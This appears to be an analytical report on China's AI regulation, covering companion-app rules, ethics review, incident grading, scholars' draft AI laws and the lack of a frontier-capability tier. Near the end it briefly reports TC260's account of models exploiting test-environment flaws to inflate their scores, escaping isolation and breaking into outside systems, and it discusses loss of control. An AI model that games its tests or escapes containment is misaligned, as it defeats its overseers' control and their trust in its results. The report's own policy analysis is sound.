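The rules apply to services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication to provide continuing emotional interaction. Examples include virtual partners and apps that comfort lonely users. Customer service bots, question-answering tools, work assistants and educational software are exempt unless they involve continuing emotional interaction. Coverage depends on what the service does for its users, so the rules can apply to one product and not to another built on the same model.

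Article 22, in the Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa (2026), requires a provider to carry out a safety assessment and send the report to the provincial office of the CAC in any of these cases:

- it launches a companion service or adds companion features to an existing one;
- new technology causes a major change in the service;
- the service has at least 1 million registered users or at least 100,000 monthly active users;
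- the service has safety risks that may affect national security or the public interest;
- the CAC or another competent department specifies a further case or asks for an assessment.

Reaching either user threshold is enough to require the assessment. A companion app with 150,000 registered users needs it if most of them open the app every month. So does an app with 1 million accounts, even if 950,000 are dormant. A successful app will usually reach the monthly threshold first because it is a tenth of the registered-user threshold.

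Every companion service, however small, needs an assessment at launch. A provider that crosses the threshold must repeat the assessment, which lets regulators review the service again. Both assessments cover the provider's safety measures and training data, how it handles users in crisis, the number and ages of its users and how long they spend on the service, its protections for minors and the elderly, and its response to complaints. Crossing the threshold does not bring a new set of permanent duties, although every provider must match its staff and content controls to the scale of its service.

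There is a good reason for such a checkpoint. An assessment at launch can only describe planned safeguards, whereas an app with 100,000 monthly users has records of what those users did and how the safeguards worked. A number is also easy to verify, unlike "social mobilization capability". But emotional harm does not depend on the size of the audience. A badly designed app with 5,000 isolated teenagers on it could be more dangerous than a dull one with millions of users. The rules deal with this by applying the main protections at every size:

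- Providers may not offer virtual partners or relatives to minors, and need a parent's consent to offer other companion services to children under 14.
- If a user shows clear signs of planning suicide or self-harm, the provider must intervene and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact.
- After every two hours of continuous use, the provider must remind the user to watch the time.
- Users must be able to leave easily, and the provider may not prolong the conversation to keep them.

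The December 2025 draft already had the threshold of 1 million registered users. Regulators changed other parts of the text more. For example, the draft would have banned services that imitate the relatives of elderly users, but the final rules only require guidance, clear risk warnings and prompt help for the elderly.

The deadline for the first assessment is not entirely clear. The summary in Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) puts it before launch, but Article 22 refers to the launch itself. The difference hardly matters for a mobile app, because app stores must check whether a companion app has completed its assessment and filing, and can refuse to list one that has not.

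Removal from app stores may also deter companies more than the fines do. A provider that refuses to correct a violation, or commits a serious one, risks an order to stop the service and a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. If the violation harms someone's life or health, the fine is 100,000 to 200,000 yuan. A company with a million users could easily pay that, but would struggle to replace the customers it would lose if the stores removed its app.

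The Chinese legal scholars Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, find the core concepts too loosely defined and the position of the regulated companies unclear. They propose separating the duties of direct and indirect providers. They also object that the rules identify vulnerable users by a single criterion, and propose considering mental condition as well. This would make the protections more accurate, since a grieving 40-year-old may be more at risk than a cheerful 75-year-old. But it would also require providers to infer users' mental health from private conversations, which raises a privacy problem.

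### Ethics review before development

The rules described so far apply to services the public can use. In spring 2026 the industry ministry and nine other bodies issued trial measures on ethics review that also cover research and development. Latham & Watkins dates the measures to 20 March, SESEC's *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development* to 2 April, and Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* to 3 April.

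The measures cover AI projects that may pose ethical risks to human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development. The organization running the project must have an ethics committee or hire an outside review centre. The project leader submits a plan, a description of the algorithms and data, a risk assessment and an emergency plan. The reviewers choose a procedure based on how likely and how serious the risks are, and normally decide within 30 days of accepting the application.

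The result is a real set of tiers, although it grades the review and not the AI system:

| Procedure | Projects | Reviewers | Usual gap between follow-up reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified | Risks no greater than those of daily life, or minor changes to an approved plan | At least two committee members | Set by the committee |
| General | Other projects with ethical risks | A meeting of at least five members | No more than 12 months |
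| Expert re-examination | Projects on the official list | The committee, then an expert group organized by the government | No more than 6 months |

A separate emergency procedure shortens the review to 72 hours in crises such as public emergencies.

The official list has three entries. The first is developing systems that integrate humans and machines and strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health. The second is developing models, applications and systems that can influence public opinion, mobilize society or shape social consciousness. The third is developing highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings with risks to safety or personal health. The industry and science ministries can change the list as needed.

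After a company's own committee approves a project on the list, the company must apply for a second review. Experts have 30 days to examine whether the committee's decision was lawful and reasonable, and the committee then makes the final decision based on their opinion. Central state-owned enterprises apply to the ministry responsible for them, and most other companies apply to their provincial authorities.

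Under Article 26, an activity may skip the second review if it is already subject to registration, filing or approval under rules such as those on algorithms or generative AI, and if those procedures include ethical requirements. This could exempt many chatbots that would otherwise fall under the second entry. The third entry is likely to matter more, because autonomous control systems often have no such filing. The power-grid agent in the earlier example influences nobody's opinions and has no public users, so the algorithm, generative AI and companion rules would not cover it, and it would probably need the expert review.

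SESEC considers the list a procedural trigger for closer review, not a formal classification system. It notes that the measures have no penalties of their own, so regulators have to rely on laws such as the Cybersecurity Law and the Data Security Law. The terms "highly autonomous" and "significant impact" are open to interpretation, and the company's own committee interprets them first. The committee has the same incentive to understate the risk as a company that grades its own product.

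Provinces are still working out how to apply the measures. In May 2026 the industry ministry started a pilot programme in provincial-level regions that host national pilot zones for AI, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026).

### Grading incidents after the event

TC260 has also published a scale for grading incidents, in a voluntary guide to emergency response for generative AI services released in September 2025. A draft released the previous December was open for comment for only two weeks.

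A provider first identifies the type of incident. Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* describes three types: harmful or illegal content, data security failures such as leaks and poisoning, and cyberattacks such as tampering with a model. MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025) lists ten. The three are probably the main types in a longer list, since LexisNexis' *TC260 Issues Practical Guide to Cybersecurity Standard* (2025) names the same three "among others" and traces them to an existing national standard on cybersecurity incidents.

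The provider then assigns one of four levels based on the importance of the affected services and data, the business losses and the harm to society. The top level, "especially major", includes large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security. The next level, "major", includes a mass leak of sensitive personal data. The lower two are "significant" and "general" in the newsletter's translation, while Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on TC260 guide on generated artificial intelligence service security emergency* calls the third level in the draft "moderate".

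Grading an incident is easier than grading a system beforehand, because the assessor can measure the damage without also estimating how likely a failure is. Measuring the damage still takes time, because a provider may not know in the first hours whether an attacker copied 10,000 records or 10 million.

The two grades can also differ widely for the same product. A retailer's customer-service bot might be a low-risk application but leak health complaints that customers typed into it, which could be a major incident. A high-risk power-grid agent might never have an incident.

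An incident grade helps a company decide how to respond, whom to notify and whether to suspend the service, while a grade given beforehand determines how much protection the system needs from the start. Under TC260's draft general guide, a company grades its application on a five-level scale during planning, then checks that every organization building or running it has a security capability at least as high as that grade. An operator that falls short would have to improve its security or be replaced by a stronger one.

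The same draft links the two kinds of grading. It refers companies to the incident guide when they write their emergency plans. After a major incident, they must test whether the safety design still works. If it does not, they must go back to the planning stage, which would include grading the application again. Regrading can correct an initial grade that understated the risk, but only after the incident has caused harm.

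The incident guide is not binding, but a related rule is. Since 1 November 2025, network operators in China have had to report cybersecurity incidents that reach the "relatively large" grade, such as those involving the personal information of more than 1 million citizens, according to Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025). The rule covers cybersecurity incidents in general, so an AI company would have to report a large data leak. Harmful advice from a chatbot, however, is not obviously a cybersecurity incident, even if many people follow it.

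### Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law

The legislature added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Under this article, Article 20, the state will support AI research and provide data and computing power. It will also improve ethical guidelines, strengthen risk monitoring, assessment and safety supervision, and encourage the use of AI in cybersecurity.

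The article creates no tiers, thresholds or categories of AI system and places no duties on developers. It sits in a chapter on support and promotion. AI Safety in China describes it as a policy signal and part of a strategy of adding AI provisions to existing laws instead of passing a separate AI law.

It does give regulators a statutory basis for supervising AI safety, which they could cite when they write new rules. But it sets no fines for breaking such rules, so the usual limits on the penalties a ministry can create would still apply.

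### One chatbot, from development to a million users

Suppose a start-up in Chengdu develops a chatbot that answers general questions and later turns it into a companion.

Before development starts, the start-up needs approval from an ethics committee if the project may pose ethical risks. A chatbot for the general public could influence opinion, so the project may also need the second review by experts. The start-up could try to use the exception for services that have to file their algorithms, but it has not launched or filed anything yet, and Article 26 does not make clear whether a future filing is enough. A cautious start-up would ask the provincial authorities.

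It then tests the chatbot on its own employees. The generative AI measures do not apply at this stage because the public has no access.

The basic duties on training data, illegal content, user agreements and complaints begin when the chatbot opens to the public. The start-up must also label generated content and verify users' identities under separate 2023 rules on synthetic media. The start-up would be wise to assume that its chatbot can influence public opinion, and therefore to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm. Under the algorithm rules, it has 10 working days after the service starts to submit the filing.

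Six months later, the start-up adds a character that remembers each user's day, asks about it in the evening and offers comfort. The service now provides continuing emotional interaction, so the companion rules apply on top of the earlier ones. The start-up must complete a safety assessment and submit a report to the provincial office of the CAC, and app stores will check that it has completed the assessment. It must also collect users' ages and emergency contacts, build a mode for minors, remind users of the time every two hours and prepare staff or systems to respond to users in crisis. If the feature changes the details in its algorithm filing, the start-up has 10 working days to update them.

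At the end of the first year, the companion has 400,000 registered users, and 100,000 of them use it in a given month. The monthly figure triggers another safety assessment. The report must cover how much time users spend on the service and how the start-up handles crises. The start-up now has data on how long people talk to the character and how often it had to call an emergency contact.

The next model can speak and recognize emotion in the user's voice. If this is a major change in the service, it requires a further assessment. The start-up decides first whether the change is major, but the provincial office can order an assessment if it disagrees.

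The companion then reaches 1 million registered users, and it is unclear whether this requires another assessment. Article 22 lists 1 million registered users and 100,000 monthly users in a single item, which the service has met since it passed the monthly figure. The start-up might reasonably argue that its last report is enough, but a new report would be a small burden compared with a dispute with the CAC. Once registrations pass 1 million, a leak of the whole user database would involve enough people to require an incident report under the 2025 rules.

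If the start-up had kept its original question-answering bot, the bot could have grown to 50 million users without reaching a numerical threshold in the algorithm, generative AI or companion rules. The start-up would still have needed an assessment and a filing because of the bot's influence on opinion, but it would have needed them at launch, when the service was small.

| Instrument | Trigger for the heavier duty | Duty | Legal force |
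|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm rules (2022) | Ability to influence public opinion or mobilize people | Security assessment; algorithm filing within 10 working days | Binding departmental rule; fines up to 100,000 yuan for failing to file |
| Generative AI measures (2023) | The same, for services open to the public | Security assessment and algorithm filing | Binding departmental rule; no fine of its own |
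| Companion rules (2026) | Launch, major change, 1 million registered or 100,000 monthly users, or serious safety risk | Safety assessment and report to the provincial CAC office | Binding departmental rule; fines up to 200,000 yuan |
| Ethics review measures (2026) | One of three listed types of project | Second review by government-organized experts, with exceptions | Binding trial measures; penalties only under other laws |
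| Incident reporting measures (2025) | Cybersecurity incident of at least "relatively large" grade | Report to the authorities | Binding |
| TC260's incident guide (2025) | Incident in a generative AI service, graded on four levels | Response suited to the level | Voluntary |
| Cybersecurity Law, Article 20 (2026) | None | None for companies; general tasks for the state | Statute, but no tier |

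## The tiers proposed in scholars' draft laws

The Chinese government has not published a draft of a national AI law. "Critical AI" and the "negative list" of AI products come from academics' drafts, which have no legal force. Some of these academics advise the government, though. Their drafts attach specific duties, permits or bans to the top tier, whereas the AI Safety Governance Framework ranks risks but specifies few consequences.

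### The legislative record

Official work on an AI law began in 2023. A few months after ChatGPT became popular, the State Council announced that it would work towards drafting one, according to DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China’s Artificial Intelligence Law*. The legislature's 2025 work plan included legislation on the "healthy development" of AI but set no date for reviewing a bill.

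On 11 May 2026 the State Council and the legislature's Standing Committee published their plans for the year. The State Council calls for faster work on comprehensive AI legislation, and on separate rules for data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI. The Standing Committee is more cautious. It asks the bodies concerned to speed up research and drafting, but will decide whether to review any bill depending on circumstances, according to Legal Daily's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026).

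The most recent official statement came on 3 November 2026 from Wang Ruomeng, a deputy department head at the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency. Wang said the government would speed up "foundational and comprehensive" AI legislation and also write rules for particular inputs and uses. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported the statement and noted that China still had no unified national AI law. Wang gave no date for a bill.

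Cities and provinces have moved faster. Outlook magazine's *AI立法地方探路* (2026) describes local AI laws as scouts for later safety rules. Academics have meanwhile written several complete drafts of a national law, and the four best known sort AI in different ways:

| Draft | Released | Sorting device | Strictest treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model AI Law, Chinese Academy of Social Sciences | August 2023, with later versions up to 3.0 | Negative list | Permit before development or sale |
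| Draft led by Zhang Linghan | March 2024 | Importance and potential harm, with a separate definition of critical AI | Registration, yearly risk assessment and special supervision |
| Nanjing University draft | April 2026 | Prohibited uses and high-risk activities | Prohibition |
| Zhejiang University draft | September 2026, with version 2.0 in November | Match between a system's abilities and its task | Prohibition |

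### The Model AI Law and its negative list

The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institution, released the first version of its Model AI Law in August 2023. Article 23 divides AI products and services into two groups. Those on a negative list need a permit, and all others need only a filing (DigiChina, *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)*, 2023).

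The list works much like the negative lists for data exports, except that AI products not on the list would still have to be filed. This duty would be wider than any in force today, because the current rules require a filing only for services that can influence public opinion or mobilize people. Article 23 would require one even for a recipe app that recommends dishes, which might be exempt under the current rules.

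A company needs the permit before it starts research and development on a listed product, including model training. The applicant must be a legal person established in China, with a Chinese citizen in charge. It also needs specialist staff, systems for quality management and ethics review, an emergency plan, and suitable premises and funding. The documents it submits include a security assessment.

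A new National AI Office would have 10 working days to do a first check of the papers and 45 days to make a decision, which it could extend by 10 days, so an applicant could wait more than two months. Each permit would have a fixed duration and scope, and the company would have to apply again if technical improvements, a new setting or a new group of users changed the risks. A developer that releases a new version every month could spend most of the year waiting for permits, unless the office decided that most updates did not change the risks.

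The office could suspend a permit after a major security incident, or after repeated incidents or penalties, and revoke it if the company failed to correct the problem in time.

The draft leaves the list to the AI office, which would write it and update it periodically. The office would consider how important a product is to economic and social development and how much harm could follow if someone attacked, tampered with, destroyed or illegally obtained it. Until the office published the list, nobody could say which products needed a permit.

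The academy has kept the negative list through several revisions. Version 1.1, dated 7 September 2023, added detail on safety and how to divide responsibility, according to Akin Gump's *Artificial Intelligence Model Law 1.1* (2023). Version 2.0 appeared in April 2024 and again combined a negative list with record-keeping. By then the drafting group had grown to include experts from one company and from 20 academies and universities, with some of the academics advising the government on AI legislation, according to MLex's *Chinese experts suggest negative list system be included in proposed AI law* (2024).

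### Article 61 and the tests in the data law

The second major draft came out on 16 March 2024. Six legal scholars from different universities, led by Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law, wrote it with an engineer from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. CSET published an English translation that May, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People’s Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024).

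Article 61 tells the state to grade and categorize AI, and takes its two tests almost unchanged from Article 21 of the Data Security Law. The Model AI Law borrows from the same source, but keeps a part that Zhang's group left out:

| | Data Security Law, Article 21 | Model AI Law, Article 23 | Zhang draft, Article 61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test | Importance of the data to economic and social development | Importance of the AI to economic and social development | Importance of the AI in economic and social development |
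| Second test | Harm to national security, public interests, or the rights of individuals or organizations | The same, plus harm to economic order | Harm to national security, the public interest, or the rights of individuals or organizations |
| Cause of the harm | Someone alters, destroys, leaks, or illegally obtains or uses the data | Someone attacks, tampers with, destroys, or illegally obtains and uses the AI | Any |
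| Top tier | Core data | Products on the negative list | Critical AI |

The difference in the third row matters in practice. Data rarely hurt anyone until a person steals, changes or misuses them, so a data law can reasonably classify data by the harm those acts would cause. But an AI system can do harm while working exactly as its developer built it. For example, a model that misses one tumour in twenty injures patients without any attacker. Article 61 counts those injuries, while a strict reading of the Model AI Law's test would ignore them.

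Article 61 also has the weaknesses of its source. It names no grades apart from critical AI and does not explain how to combine importance with harm. Regulators would write the standards and adjust them as technology, industries and uses change. Each ministry would supervise its own field under a national coordination mechanism, whereas the Model AI Law proposes a single AI regulator. As with the Framework, the clarity of the boundaries would depend on the ministries.

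### What counts as critical AI

Article 50 is more concrete. It defines four types of critical AI:

- AI used in critical information infrastructure;
- AI with a significant impact on individuals' rights and interests, such as life, freedom and dignity;
- foundation models that are large enough, measured by computing power, number of parameters and how widely people use them;
- other cases set by laws and administrative regulations.

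The first type would cover the power-grid agent in the earlier example if the authorities count the grid as critical information infrastructure. The draft does not give the figures that the third type depends on, so it is unclear which of the most capable models would qualify.

The second type departs from the aviation data standard, under which harm to an individual never raises data above the general grade. Article 50 puts a threat to one person's life or freedom in the top tier. The change suits AI, which regularly makes decisions about individuals, but it could also make the tier very large. Software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan affects people's dignity. How many such systems qualify would depend on what regulators consider "significant".

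Articles 51 to 57 contain the duties that come with the label:

| Article | Duty |
|---|---|
| 51 | Plan, build and run security measures together with the system; give priority to secure and trustworthy equipment; set rules for labelling training data and audit the work |
| 52 | Set up a dedicated security management body and publish the contact details of the person responsible |
| 53 | Register on a national platform within 7 working days of official notice that the system is critical |
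| 54 | Assess security risks at least once a year, fix the problems and report to the regulator |
| 55 | Tell users about security risks and give them a workable way to supervise the system |
| 56 | Keep an emergency plan, activate it at once after an incident and report promptly |
| 57 | Report a merger, division or dissolution, and deal with the system as the regulator requires |

Under this draft, every developer and provider, including those of ordinary AI, must assess security risks before offering a product, repeat the assessment after a significant change and keep the report for at least three years. They must also report major incidents. The critical tier mainly adds a yearly assessment, a named person and a registration, which make these duties more regular and more visible to the state.

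Article 49 of this draft requires a licence only where another law or administrative regulation already does. A developer of critical AI could otherwise build and launch its system without waiting for approval, which is the largest difference from the Model AI Law. The state would monitor the system after launch under Article 62, which provides for regular assessments, random inspections, outside audits where necessary and emergency drills.

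Regulators also decide which systems count as critical AI and announce the results, and a provider's duty to register begins when it receives its notice. This prevents companies from grading their own products low to save work. But regulators have to find the systems first, and Articles 50 to 57 don't require a company to report its systems. A start-up whose triage software has spread to 200 clinics might not hear from a regulator until something goes wrong.

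### Prohibited uses and high-risk activities

The Nanjing University draft of April 2026 has the most familiar structure of the four. Article 25 covers prohibited uses of AI, and Article 26 covers high-risk activities. Both classify AI by how people use it, so the same model could be lawful in one product and banned in another. Article 25 rules out some uses altogether, whereas the negative list and the critical tier rely on permits or yearly assessments, which allow a use if it is managed well.

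### Matching the system to the task

Zhejiang University released its draft on 24 September 2026. Over almost half a year, the drafters had cut it from 174 articles to 99 and visited more than 20 companies, according to *浙大版人工智能法专家建议稿发布* (2026) by Red Star News, which interviewed Sun Xiaoxia, head of the university's digital law institute.

Sun argues that AI risk comes from a mismatch between what a system can do (能), how reliably it thinks (智) and what people ask it to do (事), not from how powerful it is. An essay in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century*, *中国人工智能立法：从防风险到求适配* (2026), had set out the same idea in June. It criticized calls for early, strict and across-the-board regulation for treating AI as uniform, and warned that a law built around lists of risks could fail to match what the technology can do at each stage.

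The draft grades each of the three separately:

| Dimension | What the assessor considers | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| Execution ability | Autonomy, reach of its decisions, access to tools, ability to run continuously, power to change its digital or physical surroundings | Assisted processing; limited automation; high automation; autonomous execution |
| Cognitive maturity | Accuracy, consistency, robustness, handling of abnormal inputs, explainability, cybersecurity, limits on behaviour, human takeover, traceability, and whether its confidence matches how often it is right | Basic; general; higher; highly controlled |
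| Impact of the task | Interests at stake, likelihood and severity of harm, number of people affected, duration, reversibility, vulnerability of those affected, access to a remedy | Low; general; high |

Some uses are prohibited whatever their level. For the rest, a developer or operator must judge whether the first two grades suit the third. A system that can act for hours without supervision but cannot recognize an abnormal reading might be acceptable for sorting archive photographs. It would be a poor match for controlling a machine that people work beside.

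The draft presumes that a task has high impact if it concerns life and health, personal freedom, dignity, equal opportunity, major property, education and employment, social security, the courts and law enforcement, or public safety. The presumption also covers tasks that may significantly affect large numbers of people. The draft thus measures scale by the number of people affected, whereas the Framework leaves open whether "scale" means users or people affected. A power-grid agent that a dozen engineers use would count as high-impact because millions of people depend on the electricity.

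The assessment applies to a particular version, purpose and environment, so the operator has to reassess the system when any of them changes. The retailer's chatbot would need a new assessment if it gained the power to issue refunds, which would increase its execution ability, or if the retailer licensed it to a bank, which would change its task.

Sun proposes moving systems with poor results to simpler work instead of scrapping them. This is more useful than a plain "high risk" label because it shows developers that they can fix a mismatch between a system and its task by improving the system or giving it an easier task.

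But two four-level scales and one three-level scale make 48 combinations, and someone has to decide which are acceptable. Sun concedes that the drafters have yet to work out the hardest details: how to test cognitive maturity, how large a gap counts as a mismatch, and how the result should affect liability when someone gets hurt. Cognitive maturity will be especially hard to test because it combines very different properties. A model can be accurate but impossible to interrupt, and a single grade for both properties would hide that problem.

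### Rules for single actions

Version 2.0 of the Zhejiang draft came out on 7 November 2026 and focuses on AI agents. Its rules, as 杨 (2026) describes them in *浙大发布《人工智能法》建议稿2.0版*, in effect sort individual actions.

The basic duty is the same for every task. The user must be able to see what the agent is for, whom or what it will act on, which permissions it has, how long they last and whether it may pass the task to another agent. The agent may not widen its own permissions. If a user asks it to compare the prices of two restaurants, it may not order and pay.

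Stricter rules apply to actions that have serious consequences or are hard to undo, such as transferring money, sending out information, deleting important data or controlling equipment. These actions need either human confirmation in proportion to the risk or limits the user set in advance on the recipient, amount and time. Where other laws require confirmation each time, advance limits are not enough.

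Grading actions avoids having to give a general-purpose assistant a single grade, since a rule about transfers applies only when the agent makes a transfer. But it works less well for harm that builds up slowly, such as a user's growing emotional dependence on an AI companion, because the harm doesn't come from any single message.

The draft is also meant to stop companies from shifting responsibility to one another. The model developer, the agent's provider, the supplier of an outside tool and the operator each answer for the part they control. The company that deals directly with the user must accept the user's complaint, even if another company's tool caused the error, but accepting it does not make that company liable for the whole loss. Companies that hold the relevant records should normally reply to a request for them within 15 working days.

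### A hospital diagnosis model under the four drafts

Suppose a company in Wuhan develops a model that marks possible tumours on chest scans. A large hospital wants to use it, with a radiologist checking each result.

Under the Model AI Law, the company's obligations depend on whether the AI office has put diagnostic models on the negative list. If it has, the company needs a permit before it begins development, and the hospital has to wait. If the permit covers adult patients and the hospital later wants to scan children, the new group of patients may change the risks, and the company would have to apply again. If diagnostic models are not on the list, the company only has to make a filing and carry out the security testing that the draft requires of all AI, even though the product is just as dangerous.

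The Zhang draft would probably treat the model as critical AI, because a missed tumour can cost a patient's life. The company could argue that the model only marks images and the radiologist decides, but a regulator might answer that a busy radiologist who sees no mark will look less carefully. If the regulator designates the model, the company must register within 7 working days and then assess the risks every year. The hospital can use the model in the meantime. Patients would have some protection whatever the tier, because Article 35 lets people whose rights a system may significantly affect ask for an explanation and reject a decision made by AI alone.

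Under the Nanjing draft, diagnosing patients is unlikely to be a prohibited use under Article 25. The company's lawyers would then check whether the hospital's use counts as a high-risk activity under Article 26. The category depends on the activity, so the hospital's level of care would not change the answer.

The Zhejiang draft presumes high impact because the task concerns life and health. The model's execution ability is low because it assists a radiologist and cannot order treatment. The assessor would focus on the model's cognitive maturity: how many tumours it misses, whether it recognizes a blurred scan, and whether it is right nine times in ten when it reports 90 per cent confidence.

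Sun gives the example of medical imaging, where AI can analyse large numbers of scans quickly but its reasoning is limited in rare and difficult cases, so leaving those cases entirely to AI would be a mismatch. The Wuhan model might therefore pass for routine screening but fail for rare cancers in the same hospital. The hospital would have to send the difficult scans to a specialist, and it would need a reliable way to identify them before the model read them.

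| Draft | What decides the tier | When the state first steps in |
|---|---|---|
| Model AI Law | Whether diagnostic models are on the list | Before development, if they are |
| Zhang draft | Impact on the patient's life | When a regulator designates the model as critical |
| Nanjing draft | Whether diagnosis is a high-risk activity | Depends on the duties for that category |
| Zhejiang draft | Fit between the model and the type of case | Depends on the assessment and the access rules for that level |

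The Zhejiang draft comes closest of the four to how a good hospital would think about the tool. Applying it also takes the most judgement, and a small county hospital may have nobody able to exercise it. The Zhang draft is cruder but easier to apply, because the regulator makes one decision about the model and every hospital can rely on it.

### Whether a unified law is premature

State media have published the argument that China should wait to pass a unified AI law. Its clearest advocate is Zhi Zhenfeng, a researcher at the law institute of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, the academy that produced the Model AI Law. In his interview with Legal Daily, Zhi defended the current approach of writing rules for one field at a time and passing a unified law when conditions are ripe.

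Zhi gives three reasons. First, small, quickly made rules have already dealt with practical problems such as recommendation algorithms and the misuse of face recognition. Second, industries use AI so differently that a law covering all of them could end up containing only empty principles. Third, court cases, local laws and trial rules are producing experience that a later national law can draw on. Zhi wants legislators to understand how AI develops, how industries use it and how the existing rules work before they begin.

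The second reason is the strongest, and the drafts support it. The Model AI Law leaves its list to an office that does not exist, Article 50 leaves its figures blank, and the Zhejiang draft leaves open what counts as a mismatch. If the legislature passed any of the three, companies would still have to wait for someone to set the boundaries between tiers.

Advocates of a law reply that the piecemeal approach causes its own problems. Wang Yi, another scholar at the academy's law institute, argues that China's scattered AI rules lack a common purpose, so they leave some gaps and duplicate supervision elsewhere. In *可信任导向下人工智能立法的目的重构与规范展开*, Wang (2026) calls for a dedicated law built on public trust, with classification and grading among its principles. The start-up with the companion chatbot illustrates the duplication Wang describes, since it faces several overlapping assessments for one product.

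Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026) reports that companies also complained to the Zhejiang drafters about repeated compliance work, too many procedures before launch and heavy burdens on small firms, and that scholars interviewed for the article said the draft offers remedies. On this view, a unified law could reduce regulation for many companies. Sun adds that the lack of a principle connecting values with regulatory tools has held up the move from scattered rules to a comprehensive law. The matching idea is meant to supply that principle.

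*人工智能法：必要性与可行性* (Yang Jianjun, Zhang Linghan, Zhou Hui and colleagues, 2024), co-written by members of both earlier drafting teams, argues for an AI law. It treats safety and development as goals that support each other, so a law on safety need not slow the industry. The journal's editors wrote that most academics had come to favour faster legislation but still disagreed about its aims, structure and rules. Calls for a law have grown more urgent as AI agents have spread. At a conference in Tianjin in September 2026, the law dean Li Shuguang called for a basic AI law soon and proposed identifying risks by both setting and capability, according to China Science Daily's *专家学者探讨如何解决AI时代的法治难题* (2026).

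The Collingridge dilemma, which several experts raised in Procuratorate Daily's *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？* (2026), makes timing difficult for both sides. A new technology is easy to regulate, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, companies and users depend on the technology and changing it is expensive. The newspaper describes an emerging consensus that China cannot expect to write one comprehensive law in a single step, but also cannot let the technology develop unchecked. It also attributes gaps in regulation to each ministry's habit of managing only its own area.

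The two camps' methods are fairly similar. Zhi accepts that a unified law should come eventually, and recommends moving algorithm filing and security assessment from departmental rules into higher-ranking law in due course. The Zhejiang drafters worked alongside researchers preparing two local regulations for Hangzhou, the kind of local experiment Zhi recommends.

They disagree about how much legislators need to know before they start. Legislators need to know much more to say which diagnostic models are dangerous than to say who decides, what a company may do while it waits, and how large the fine is if it ignores the decision. Ministries cannot set those fines alone, because the penalties they can create are limited. Dai Xin, a vice-dean of Peking University's law school, suggested a law of roughly this kind in the same Legal Daily interview. It would set out the values that all AI companies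 must respect and each authority's powers and procedures, and leave room for experiment in the details.

A short law along those lines could be ready well before anyone agrees on 48 combinations of ability and task. It would have to avoid the problem with the Data Security Law, which created its upper grades years before most companies could find out what belonged in them. It could, for example, set a deadline for each ministry to publish its list and assign a default tier to systems that no ministry has graded by then.

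## Whether any tier covers frontier or catastrophic capability

A model that can find unknown flaws in software or guide a novice through growing a virus can do so as soon as training ends, before anyone builds a product on it. Most Chinese tiers would not cover the model at that point, because they depend on the service a company offers, the number of people who use it or the sector it operates in.

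The export controls that two ministries proposed in October 2026 come closest to an official tier for frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose models at a given time. They sort models by computing power, size and world ranking, but would apply only when technology leaves China. Version 3.0 of TC260's Framework discusses catastrophic risk and loss of control but doesn't grade either. The clearest danger thresholds come from a research laboratory and a safety organization, and they are not legally binding.

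### A test for a frontier tier

A tier covers frontier capability if a model can qualify for it before deployment based on what it can do, regardless of how it will be used. A rule for hospital software fails this test because it depends on where the software is used. A threshold of 1 million users fails because an unreleased model has no users. A threshold for computing power can pass, since computing power is a rough proxy for capability and the developer knows the figure before release.

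A first check at deployment misses risks that arise earlier. Developers give unreleased models access to tools during testing, and an attacker can steal a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. TC260 reports in version 3.0 that some models exploited flaws in the test environment to improve their test scores, escaped their isolation and broke into real outside systems.

The size of the possible harm is separate from how capable the system is. An agent that runs a power grid could black out a region even if it is far less capable than the best chatbots. A tier for dangerous uses would cover that agent but miss the country's most capable model if it were used to correct essays, even if the model could also write attack code for anyone who asked.

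| Candidate | Does ability decide entry? | Can a model enter before deployment? | Does the tier apply whatever the use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework's grading criteria | In part | Unclear | No |
| Official list for ethics review | For influence over opinion; in part for autonomy | Yes | Only for influence over opinion |
| Zhang draft, Article 50, foundation models | Through computing power and parameters | Unclear | Yes |
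| Nanjing draft, Articles 25 and 26 | No | Only for a planned use | No |
| Zhejiang draft | Only in combination with the task | Only for a planned task | No |
| Draft export controls | Yes | Yes, but only on export | For most thresholds |

Among the rules already in force, the ethics review measures come closest to covering frontier or catastrophic capability. Review starts before development, and one entry on the official list covers models that can influence public opinion, whatever product they end up in. That entry would probably cover a frontier chatbot, but it would not cover a model that could design a toxin without being able to influence public opinion. The entry for highly autonomous systems applies only in settings with risks to safety or health.

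### What TC260 writes about catastrophic risk

In its opening statement of principles, TC260 calls for research into shared guidelines for catastrophic AI risks. It also lists human survival and development among the interests that justify prompt action, along with individual rights, the public interest and national security. The aviation regulator's table for grading data does not include human survival.

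Another principle concerns loss of control, especially runaway behaviour by agents. TC260 wants laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response that keep AI under human control at all times. In the preface, it also warns about recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, which then improves itself further. TC260 sees signs that this process is accelerating and warns that its speed and direction may exceed what people can predict and control.

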